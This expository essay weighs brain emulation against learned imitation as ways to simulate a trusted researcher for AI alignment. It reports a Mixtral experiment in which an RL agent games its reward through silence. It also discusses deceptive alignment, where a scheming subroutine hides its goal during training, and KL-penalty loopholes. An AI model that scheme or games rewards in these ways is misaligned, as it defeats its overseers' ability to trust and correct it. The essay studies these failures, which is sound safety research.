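Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, which leaks back toward its resting value V_rest at a speed set by τ. R is the neuron's electrical resistance, sⱼ(t) is the signal arriving from neuron j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. These are forward dynamics. A learning brain needs a second equation for the connection strengths:

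dwᵢⱼ/dt = F(firing of i and j, local chemistry, recent history)

An emulation with frozen connections sets F to zero. In a real brain F is a collection of processes that work at different speeds.

| Process | Timescale | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Firing and signalling across synapses | Milliseconds to seconds | Well-tested equations, though the detail each neuron needs is disputed |
| Brief strengthening and weakening of synapses | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Reasonable models |
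| Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Minutes to hours | Models that fit particular laboratory experiments |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Partial |
| Slow reorganization of memory, habit and temperament | Months to years | Very little that a modeller could use |

Forward dynamics also seem fairly tolerant of errors. Many people who lose a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. Location matters, since a small stroke in the wrong place can take away speech. But small errors scattered through an emulation might do surprisingly little harm to a conversation.

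Suppose the forward dynamics are right but the connections are frozen. The emulation can answer a question about a theorem it has known for years. It can hold the question in mind because neurons can sustain a pattern of activity for a while without any lasting change. But when its attention moves on, it forgets the exchange. The nearest human case is Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the inner part of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterward he could hold an intelligent conversation, but minutes later he would not know it had happened. He could still learn some new motor skills with practice, so his connections were far from frozen, and an emulation with no plasticity would be worse off than he was.

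Such a copy couldn't do research. After a month on a problem, a mathematician can see at a glance what took an hour on the first day. The frozen copy would start each time with the first day's abilities. It could keep a notebook, but it would have to reread it constantly, and once the notes ran to more than it could read and hold in mind at once, adding more would help little. Even one of Leake's one-day intervals is too long for it, because the user has to remember in the afternoon what happened that morning.

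### Slightly wrong update rules

An emulation that learns, but by slightly wrong rules, presents a subtler problem. It is somewhat like a person on a long course of some drug, who is recognizably the same but learns, feels and reacts a little differently. The comparison is useful, although the usual examples vary in quality.

Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories while the drug is active. But they work by strengthening inhibition between neurons, so they impair learning by changing the forward dynamics within the hour. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, are a closer fit. They begin to block serotonin reabsorption within hours, but mood usually takes weeks to improve, which suggests that the brain slowly adapts to them. Some patients also report that their emotions feel flatter. Sleep loss is another reasonable example. People who miss a night's sleep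 learn less the next day, and those who miss sleep after learning tend to retain a little less.

The weakest example is the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. A common variant changes a single amino acid and makes the enzyme less active. Early studies linked this variant to better working memory, but pooled analyses later found little or no effect on most cognitive tests. If anything, this supports the case for emulation, because it shows that a real molecular difference can leave thinking more or less unchanged.

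Learning and emotion are sensitive to chemistry that no wiring diagram contains, yet millions of people take SSRIs, which alter that chemistry, for years and still keep their values and do good research. An emulation with an error of that size might be acceptable. But a living brain can partly compensate for a drug, and an emulation may lack the means to compensate for its errors. For example, a synapse grows stronger when the neuron before it helps to make the neuron after it fire. The stronger synapse makes the two fire together more often, which strengthens it further. In a living brain, slower processes keep this growth in check by scaling the synapses back. If the emulation's balance between strengthening and scaling back is slightly off, its activity could drift toward seizure or silence, or settle into a state that no living brain can reach.

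The rules for how synapses change are hard to measure because the methods that can resolve individual synapses and their molecules across a brain also destroy the tissue. Researchers can image a synapse in full detail only once, but they need to know how it changes over time. They can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in different ways and chemically fix them at different times, although these neurons may not behave as they do in a brain. They could also simulate a synapse's chemistry molecule by molecule, but even a few seconds of activity would take an enormous amount of computation.

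Scientists might need to work out the update rules only once, because the rules are probably much the same in all healthy people, who differ mostly in their wiring. They might not even need a particular researcher's own rules. If the designers would have accepted any of several candidates, a copy with one candidate's memories and another's way of learning should not worry them much. But the rules must be human and must work together, which is still far more than anyone can supply today.

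### Worms, fish, flies, mice and people

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has a faithful emulation of it. As of 2025, the best recordings covered about half its neurons for minutes at a time, partly because the worm bends and thrashes, which makes the cells inside it hard to follow. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm, has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that carry electrical current) and a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm crawls toward food in a realistic zigzag. None of the worm models they surveyed includes neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry much of the signalling outside the worm's synapses.

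The zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can watch most of its brain at once. One group used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from a single fish to predict how neurons in 20 other fish respond as the eyes move, and got the overall pattern right. Another project recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected that larva's connectome in 2026. Researchers rarely have both kinds of data from one animal. With both, they can test how much of a neuron's behaviour they can infer from its structure.

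The best evidence that wiring alone can produce a good deal of behaviour comes from fruit flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from a fly's connectome. They gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted only one number, the global strength of all synapses, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors strongly activated a neuron that extends its feeding tube. Even this crude model agreed with experiments on 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. But fly brains differ unusually little between animals, and experience shapes a mammal's cortex much more than it shapes a fly's brain. The model's neurons were also silent until stimulated, and it could not learn.

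Work in 2026 has mostly extended this approach. In March the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain of 139,255 neurons driving a virtual body that walked, turned and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated brain has no plasticity and cannot form a memory. In September *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on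 one track and made little use of what it saw.

Lifelike behavior can be misleading evidence that a brain has been emulated correctly. In *The digital sphinx*, published in August, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network rather than the worm's wiring. How naturally an emulated researcher talked could be misleading in the same way if a learned component produced her speech.

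Mammals are much further off. In the 2025 survey, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, out of some 70 million in the whole brain. A leading model of mouse visual cortex simulated about 52,000 neurons in detail and 179,000 surrounding ones more simply, and its builders inferred the connections from many separate datasets. No foreseeable technique will record every neuron in a mouse, because light scatters too much in deep tissue. The mouse is therefore the first animal on the list for which researchers will have to infer function from structure, as they would for a person.

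A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has run a human-scale simulation of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of real speed. The wiring came from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and each simulated neuron had about 600 synapses, several times fewer than a real one. The run showed that computers can handle the number of neurons, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone could copy the author.

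### What a scan would cost

Estimates for scanning a human brain differ by a factor of more than 200, mainly because they assume different microscopes. The high end comes from scaling up existing electron microscopy. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, with another $7–21 billion for people to correct errors in the reconstructed neurons. A human brain has roughly 2,400 to 3,000 times the volume. At the same speed and price, imaging it would take 240,000 to 300,000 microscope-years and cost $500–900 billion, excluding proofreading.

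Expansion microscopy could make the figure much lower. One team used it to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace the neurons. At that pace, a microscope running all year would cover 1.3 cubic millimetres, so a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 900,000 microscope-years. A different microscope, which costs $175,000–250,000, collects data about 56 times as fast, but its images are far too coarse for tracing. If engineers could combine its speed with the first team's resolution, which nobody has done, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a brain in a year, and they would cost $3–4 billion. Technicians would also have to process the tissue. Cutting the brain into 1.2 million one-millimetre blocks and spending an hour and a half on each would take about 1,000 people a year, and every extra round of staining to identify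 more proteins would add to that.

The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) at a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per point. The best compression tested on such data shrinks it up to 128-fold, to around 20 exabytes, or 20 million terabytes. The finished wiring diagram would be much smaller, perhaps a few petabytes, so most of the storage is needed only until the tracing is complete.

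These costs don't include working out the update rules. If it costs $100 to grow a neuron, stimulate it, fix it and read out its molecular state, a million such measurements would cost $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $10 billion, more than the cheap version of the scan. Nobody knows which number is closer to what is needed. It depends on whether each type of neuron follows its own simple rule or whether the rules change with the neuron's surroundings.

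Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, based on a simple extrapolation from the mouse that assumes today's equipment prices and nearly automatic proofreading. His optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is lower, at tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, so he must be assuming that prices keep falling. He allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of 20 to 50 years. For brains with fewer than a million neurons, he expects a well-validated emulation within three to eight years. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Muir (2026) gave a similar outlook for the Allen Institute, a brain research organization, with a small animal emulated in the next several years and a human possibly within our lifetime. Better AI should speed up the tracing and the design of experiments, but gels still take hours to set and neurons take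 months to mature.

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their builders will have to combine data from many brains. This is more troubling than the date, because a generic emulation wouldn't be a copy of a particular person whom people could trust, and averaging the synapses of many decent people might not produce a decent person.

Christiano's scheme requires less computation because nobody has to run the copy. But its description of the person still has to contain enough data to determine how they would learn and change. Twenty minutes of recordings from a hundred neurons is far too little.

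### Minutes, months and centuries

An emulation that runs for only a few minutes needs roughly the right wiring, synapse signs and strengths, and levels of the main neuromodulators. Its connections might not need to change during the run. The designers could test such a copy fairly directly by asking the original the same questions before the scan. But a few minutes is too short for the work that a sealed simulation is meant to do. A chain of fresh copies passing notes, as in Leake's scheme, would not help much, because each copy would have only minutes to understand everything the earlier ones had written.

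An emulation that runs for months needs working update rules, including rules for whatever the brain does during sleep, and researchers lack even the data to check an emulation over that length of time. One of the longest large recordings from a mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues describe followed about 75,000 neurons for close to 20 hours, spread over six days. In flies, researchers have recorded about 15 hours over a week, from a small number of cells. Some people have had implants for years, but these sample a tiny part of the brain. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* proposes a sensible test for a simulated worm, which is that it should keep acting like the real animal without accumulating error. Worms live for about two weeks, and no worm model has passed this test. Still, runs of months may be possible in principle. The drug examples suggest that a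 person can live with some disturbance of the brain's chemistry for that long, and designers could run trial copies for a few months before sealing the simulation.

Over centuries, it becomes unclear what counts as a faithful emulation, because no human brain has run for three hundred years and the copy has nothing to match. If the model includes the molecular processes of ageing, a faithful copy of a forty-year-old will decline as people do and may have dementia long before the work is finished. If the designers leave ageing out, the brain will keep learning far beyond the span for which its rules evolved, and they will have to decide how it makes room for new memories and which old ones it may lose. Those decisions could affect what the researcher cares about in year three hundred, and the designers could not work out the right choices from any scan of the original.

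## Learned imitation: what a good predictor of a researcher does and does not guarantee

The builders of a learned imitation record what a researcher does and train a model to predict it. They don't need to know how synapses change or how a brain ages, so they avoid nearly every measurement problem that emulation faces. But they lose the main reason to trust an emulation in unfamiliar situations, which is that it works the way the original brain does.

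Wyeth's *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* (2025) argues that an AI aligned with a person must contain a detailed model of what the person values and also care about those values, and that making it care is surprisingly hard. Imitation needs only the model, because a running model of a person pursues that person's values as the person would. But the model has to keep acting like the person in new circumstances and over long runs, which Wyeth called "nontrivial", and a sealed simulation consists almost entirely of those conditions.

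### Log loss

Behaviour cloning trains a model to imitate a researcher from a recording of her work. The recording is a long list of situations, each paired with what she did next, such as the next word she typed. A situation is everything she had seen and done up to that moment, as far as the recording captures it. The model takes a situation and returns a probability for every possible action. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the action she took.

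They score each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual action. Suppose the researcher reads a colleague's proof and writes "wrong":

Model A gave "wrong" a probability of 0.8: loss = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22
Model B gave "wrong" a probability of 0.1: loss = −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30

Training minimises the average prediction error over the whole recording. To run the finished model, a computer draws an action at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the record, and feeds the longer record back to the model as the next situation. This loop continues throughout a sealed simulation, so the model's input soon consists almost entirely of what it or other imitators wrote.

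The average loss usually can't reach zero, because people are not perfectly predictable. If p stands for the researcher's true probabilities and q for the model's, then

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is her unpredictability, given what the recording shows. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from hers, averaged over the actions she takes, and is zero only when the two match. So if a model's loss is close to the minimum on recordings it wasn't trained on, its probabilities are close to hers in situations like the recorded ones. This similarity includes her style, her knowledge and much of her judgement, since judgement shows in what people write.

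However, a model can have an excellent average score and still be badly wrong about the decisions on which the safety argument depends. Suppose one recorded decision in 10,000 shows how the researcher treats people over whom she has power, and the model gives her actual choice in each of these a probability of 1%. Each of those decisions has a loss of 4.6, but together they add less than 0.0005 to the average.

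Log loss also penalises some mistakes far more than others. A model's loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to something the researcher occasionally does, but increases by only about 0.01 each time it gives 1% to something she would never do. Training therefore tends to produce models that leave a little probability on many things she would never do, and each of these has many chances to occur in a long run.

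Situations that nobody recorded, such as a researcher's third century of isolation or her first look at a theory not yet invented, add nothing to the loss. Distribution shift is the machine-learning term for the difference between the situations in training and those in which the model is used. The model's behaviour in unrecorded situations depends on the design of the network and the training procedure, which tend to favour simple rules that fit all the data. Most of the dispute about imitation is over whether a network will learn a rule like "do what this person would do".

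### Cohen and Hutter's safety argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the best-developed case for optimism in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine), arguing that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a person. Since training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from a person, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain in detail how training would fail.

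They reply to six such explanations. Most involve a subroutine inside the imitator that has its own goal and takes control of the output. This would violate the premise that only the researchers steer the result.

Deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, is the explanation that most threatens a sealed run. A scheming subroutine predicts well during training so that training does not alter it, then pursues its own goal once the model is in use. In a sealed simulation, it would have centuries to do so without further training or supervision. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subroutine could arise only by helping to predict the next action. It would not need to represent a world that continues after the current prediction, let alone a later stage in which deception is useful. They add that the network would also need a part that works out what the human would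 do. During training, the scheming subroutine would only approve that part's output, which contributes nothing to the prediction, so training should gradually remove the subroutine or put its parameters to better use.

The second answer seems stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing what a subroutine would believe. But Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it depends on the network's design and is not conclusive. The argument is also harder to make when the schemer and the part that predicts humans share parameters.

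Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a good predictor must decide which thoughts to think in order to be accurate, and that it might seize more resources to become more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part of the predictor making these decisions has never had a visible effect outside the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest model it could form of its own actions is that they affect only that calculation. This argument works for an imitator trained on recordings of humans. It is weaker if the imitator keeps training on its own transcripts during a sealed run, because its choices then affect what it later has to predict. Researchers who say much the same thing every day are easier to predict than those who have new ideas, so the training could make the simulated researchers duller even without any scheming.

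Christiano's worry that a search could find a hostile agent instead of the person also applies to predictors. In his version, distant intelligent beings predict the human data correctly until a well-timed "mistake" serves their interests. The moment when sealed researchers write down a goal for a superintelligence would suit them especially well. The beings would have to guess which of many important and exploitable worlds the data came from. Cohen and Hutter point out that a predictor could instead suppose that the data came directly from one of those worlds, a simpler explanation that leaves out the beings. Their argument is persuasive, but it depends on the relative lengths of two programs that nobody has written.

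David Krueger objected that an imitator might learn "achieve X as well as possible" instead of "achieve X as a human would", because the first idea is simpler. The reply is that a predictor has to fit all its data, and a rule under which people act like people in most contexts but like perfect planners in a few would be oddly complicated. This addresses exceptions within the data, but it is less reassuring about a rule that switches to perfect planning only in situations that have never occurred, because such a rule fits every recording.

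The writer Gwern Branwen raises another objection, that an imitator might act as if it were continuing a story about an AI that conquers the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human writing such a story couldn't devise a plan that works in reality, so an imitation of that human couldn't either. A sealed run faces a milder version of this problem. A transcript of researchers shut away for a hundred years may resemble the novels in a model's human-written training data more than the research, and novels about isolated communities rarely end with a careful report. If the model continued the transcript as a novel, its answer would be useless as advice, even if it were good fiction.

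### Total power and the standard of survival

One critic of the paper agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. The critic argued that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do if they could. The critic thought imitators were probably safe anyway, because they would not be powerful enough to take over. A defender of the paper answered that people usually gain power slowly and want it less the more they have, and that a good imitator would do the same.

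Neither reason for comfort applies to a sealed simulation. In Christiano's version, the researcher has complete power over the inner world from the first day instead of gaining it gradually. The researcher's answer becomes the goal of the AI outside, and the scheme works only if that answer has enormous influence. The premise about extinction is more plausible, since it is hard to imagine many people choosing extinction however powerful they became. But that judgment rests on general knowledge of people, because training supplies no examples of people with this much power.

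Even if Cohen and Hutter are entirely right, "would not cause extinction" is much too low a standard for an answer that a powerful AI will act on. Like Wyeth's weak upload sufficiency, it permits goals that nearly everyone would hate, such as a permanent tyranny. An imitator that would never accept extinction could also cause it by sincerely returning a definition of value that contains an error. Their argument concerns what the imitator itself does. Cohen and Hutter warn in their conclusion that the dangerous artificial agents are those trained to be as competent as possible at long-term planning. The outer AI in Christiano's proposal is that kind of agent, because it maximises a number without restriction, and connecting it to a safe imitator doesn't make it safe.

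### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but a listener would need an astonishing understanding of the speaker to give the last word a 20% probability after hearing the others. The internet probably contains lists in which a number is followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the number to predict them. Authors may spend days on a passage that the model must predict in a few hundred steps of computation. Predicting human errors also takes skill, and an actress who knows someone well enough to play his mistakes convincingly is not prone to them herself.

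If a very good imitator works this way, then the imitator does the thinking in a sealed simulation, and the researcher is a role it plays. The safety argument therefore depends on the imitator continuing to play that role in situations where the researcher was never recorded.

Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was the intended point. Some objected that the title goes further than this. We can't tell from the training task alone how the trained model makes its predictions. The most efficient way to predict a mathematician's next line may be to reason through roughly the same steps she would. This is probably truer of a model no cleverer than she is than of a much cleverer one, and nobody knows at what level of ability that would change.

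In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth accepted Yudkowsky's argument and restated it in terms of the amount of computation required. A simulation of a person produces one plausible action each time it runs, but training needs the probability of the action the person actually took. Estimating that probability from the simulation would require running it many times and counting how often the action occurred. If the action had one chance in a million, this could take millions of runs. Training therefore favours a cleverer method of prediction, and with it perhaps a cleverer mind.

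But if the person is deterministic, predicting them is no harder than simulating them, because one run gives the only possible action, which has a probability of one. People seem random partly because a transcript leaves out most of what determines their next action. Wyeth would therefore give the model rich data from the person's brain and body, which should make their actions far easier to predict and leave a plain simulation at little disadvantage. He would also train the model from scratch, because an existing large model might start out much smarter than the person.

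This argument is good in the limit, but recordings of a hundred neurons are far from that limit. The sealed run also has no brain to record, so the model has to generate the missing brain states itself. It can do that only if training has already made it something like a working simulation of the researcher.

### Keeping the outside world out of the model

Wyeth later added a note naming what he considered the biggest obstacle to his plan. The inputs to the model must entirely screen off the world beyond the person, so that the model never has to predict it. In symbols, if a is her next action, x the recorded inputs and w everything else in the world, the condition is

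P(a | x, w) = P(a | x)

Suppose the researcher opens an email about a failed experiment and starts rewriting her paper. If the recording includes the email, the model only has to predict how she reacts. If it doesn't, the model can do well only by predicting the email, which requires predicting the experiment's result and therefore something about nature. Yudkowsky had similarly observed that perhaps no human would be clever enough to predict what happens next in a news story. Whenever the recording leaves out an input, training rewards the model for knowing things that the researcher doesn't know.

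In a sealed run, such a model may also invent events in the outside world. If it has learned that news interrupts the researcher's work every few days, it may write as though news had arrived. The simulated researcher might then respond to wars that never happened, or to an invented message from the AI outside. No real signal would have entered the simulation, but the researchers' conclusions would partly depend on the model's guesses about the outside world.

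Wyeth thought the solution was to record the person in a very carefully constructed environment, but was unsure how difficult this would be. Cameras and software in a closed office could log everything a researcher reads, hears and does. This would also make the recordings more like the simulation. But what she writes there may depend on earlier experiences that were never recorded, such as a conversation from ten years ago. She is also unlikely to stay for more than a few months, a small fraction of the intended run.

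### Byrnes's objection

An imitator could pass all these tests and still be unable to do the work if it doesn't learn over a long project as a researcher does. Byrnes, who imagined the sealed datacenter of geniuses, supported this objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* with the following example. A deep Q network, an early game-playing AI, starts by playing the Atari game Breakout at random and improves over a million updates to its weights (the adjustable numbers in the network). A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trains on the record of all this play. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it predict one move after another.

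To keep improving as the Q network did, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce millions of weight changes in another network using only its own temporary activity. Byrnes granted that an ideal imitator, one that could search every computable program, would find the Q network's learning algorithm and run it, but a real transformer can only find the closest match among the functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. He argued that, in practice, to learn what happens after millions of steps of a learning algorithm, the builders would have to run those steps with real weights changing, and they would then no longer be relying on imitation.

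He made the same point with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks as input. Byrnes predicted that it would fail at tricky problems that go beyond the books, because the concepts build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without an understanding of matrices, and the model has to work everything out again for each word it produces, with the same weights and a limited number of layers. A human student takes weeks to learn the subject, but her brain changes as she reads, so she can build on what she has already understood.

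A commenter replied that the layers aren't a fixed limit, because each word the model writes goes back in at the first layer. The model could work out an idea slowly, write down an explanation that suits it, and build on that explanation later. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just one more page of textbook. Nobody had run the experiment when they argued about this in March 2026. The commenter also mentioned that further training by reward might teach a model to write itself better explanations. That may be so, but such training goes beyond imitation. Today's leading models have also been trained by reward, so their research doesn't settle whether a pure imitator could do it.

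Other commenters pointed to published systems that seem to have learned, through imitation, how to learn. One cited a paper in which an imitator, trained on another agent's learning history, improved much faster than that agent had. Byrnes compared this to beating a video game boss in two tries after watching a friend take twenty, which shows that the viewer learned the trick but not whether they learned how to discover tricks. The commenter conceded that the paper's graph did not show the imitator surpassing the agent it imitated, but still thought related work showed learning on new tasks.

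The most useful reply for a sealed simulation was that the limit applies to transformers, not to imitation in general. A network with a rich memory that it updates at every step could, in principle, use short stretches of a researcher's work to learn how she learns, because the same rules apply repeatedly. It would infer these update rules from her behaviour, whereas an emulation's builders would try to infer them from tissue. Wyeth also wanted an imitator that learns as the person learns, and said that running one safely for a long time would require a good theory of how such systems generalise. He was trying to develop that theory but had not got far.

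Without such a theory, the designers can freeze the imitator or add their own learning procedure, such as regular retraining on its own transcripts. A frozen imitator would have an advantage over an emulation with frozen connections because it can read far more notes at once, but if Byrnes is right, it would still stall when the work needed truly new ideas. If the designers add a learning procedure, the mind of year three hundred depends on a rule that came from engineers rather than the researcher, and the low log loss that justified trusting the original model doesn't justify trusting that later mind. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes this problem for ordinary products. Developers now freeze a coding assistant, test it and release it, but an assistant that keeps learning drifts away from the version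 they tested. Developers could test that assistant again, but nobody can retest an imitator during a sealed run.

### Optimising a system that began as an imitator

Most of these arguments concern pure imitators, but leading language models are no longer pure imitators. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it to earn a higher reward. They penalise the model for moving too far from the original predictor, to stop it from behaving bizarrely in pursuit of reward. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2025) showed why this penalty can fail in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

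Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small. Neither limits KL(agent‖person), which is what the designers care about. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1% to something the person would never do. This adds only about 0.01 to KL(person‖imitator). An agent that does it every time in that situation has an infinite divergence from the person, but its divergence from the imitator is ln 100, or about 4.6, which a moderate penalty may allow.

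The main theorem shows that such openings always exist for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Take any goal U and any kind of event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a way of acting that scores close to the maximum on U and satisfies, in bits,

KL(agent‖imitator) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

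K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The third term is the complexity of a single number that combines v, the score to be reached, with ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d is small. Δ denotes the whole right-hand side.

The proof uses the kind of switching rule that Krueger's objection left open. For every explanation of the person's behaviour, there is a second that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the actions that best pursue U. The second takes at most Δ more bits to write down, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. No amount of data from before E can separate the two. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the switch a probability of about 2^−Δ, and an agent can make the switch while diverging from the imitator by at most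 Δ bits in total, however long it then runs.

More recordings of the person help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this improvement is extremely slow. The improvement hardly matters in a sealed simulation, because a simple unprecedented event is guaranteed to occur as soon as the calendar inside shows a year later than any in the recordings.

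Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student, whose lines Mixtral wrote, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added almost none. With the 10-nat limit, the agent did this only some of the time. A third model compared the transcripts and preferred plain Mixtral as the teacher about 89% of the time over the 20-nat agent and 85% of the time over the 10-nat agent.

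A KL divergence limit of 10 nats lets an optimiser settle on behaviour to which the predictor assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even that share of real teachers would answer a shy student with repeated silence. The experiment shows that an optimiser can find a simple and quite inhuman policy while staying close to a good imitator by this standard measure. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian and the theorem relies on near-perfect pursuit of a goal being simple, whereas silence is simple for other reasons.

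A sealed simulation that only samples from a pure predictor avoids most of this danger, because a switch with probability 2^−Δ will almost never come up by chance. The designers would have to avoid rewarding the simulated researchers for good proofs or clear writing. Even picking the best of a thousand sampled textbooks is weak optimisation, since it can find behaviour that the model produces once in a thousand tries. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which declines to act and asks a human for help when its plausible explanations of the person conflict, but a sealed simulation has no human to ask.

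## Mixed methods: emulations with learned parts and imitators trained on brain data

A real project would probably combine emulation, which takes its rules from biology, with imitation, which learns them through training. People building an emulation will find parts of the brain they can't measure, and the obvious remedy is to train a network to model those parts. People building an imitator can add brain recordings to the transcripts it trains on, hoping to make it think more like the person. Designs can therefore range from pure emulation to pure imitation, differing in what data they use, what the builders leave to training, and how much they preserve of the way the original person changes over time.

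### Emulations with learned parts

Plans for emulating large brains already include some machine learning. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest starting with worms and young fish, in which researchers can measure both a neuron's structure and its behaviour. A model trained on those pairs could then estimate the behaviour of a neuron in a larger brain from its shape and molecules alone. In one study of mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, which is some evidence that this can work. Zanichelli and colleagues are writing about brains in general, and they don't address whether an emulation would preserve anyone's personality.

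A part learned this way is fairly easy to defend, because the builders train it on measurements of the thing it replaces. Without such measurements, they can still adjust the unknown numbers until the whole model does something the real brain does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the circuits that detect motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with wiring taken from electron microscopy. The wiring left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong one synapse is between a given pair of types. The researchers set all of these by training the model to work out how things move in video clips, without recordings of neurons.

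The trained models worked surprisingly well. Taken together, they correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming, which experimenters had already established. But some of the 50 versions the researchers trained did the task in the wrong way. In a real fly, a cell called T4c responds to upward motion. In one group of versions it preferred downward motion, and in another it had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the group with T4c right, 5.316 for the group with it reversed and 5.357 for the group with no preference. The first two errors differ by less than half a percent, presumably because the trained network that read the model's output had learned to compensate for the reversal.

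One recording from a real T4c cell is enough to reject the wrong versions and to determine how two of the cells that feed T4c must behave. Nobody can make that recording for most cells in a human brain. However, Lappalainen and colleagues found in tests on artificial networks that wiring predicts activity much better when each neuron connects to few others, as neurons in real brains do. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. When the researchers also had rough estimates of the connections' strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 throughout.

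Other fly models have used other training signals. Shiu's feeding model has a single adjusted number, which was set using one neuron's response to sugar. A 2024 model by Cowley and colleagues learned to reproduce the courtship behaviour of male flies, including males in which the experimenters had silenced one type of visual neuron. In all of these models the connections stay fixed once training ends, so the learned numbers affect only how the model responds from moment to moment.

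In 2026 an opponent of brain-emulation research, whose main worry was that partial emulations would speed up AI, argued that each learned part used to fill a gap also weakens the safety case for the finished copy. People trust an emulation because it runs the same algorithms as a human brain. Many algorithms could do the job of a missing part, and few would closely match the human one. Testing whether a patched brain works is also much easier than testing whether it is human or good. Training will therefore tend to make the copy more capable without making it much more like the original.

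The critic imagined a copy that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges. In such a copy, the builders have the wiring and signalling right but don't know how neurons learn, so they substitute a learning rule trained to work as well as the real one. Over half a minute the rule changes almost nothing, and the copy talks and reasons as the original would. After a month, everything the copy has learned in that time has come through the trained rule. A researcher can master a new branch of mathematics under either of two rules, but one of them may also leave the researcher a little less troubled by a colleague's distress each year. The builders trained the rule for the mathematics, so the training would not have corrected this other effect.

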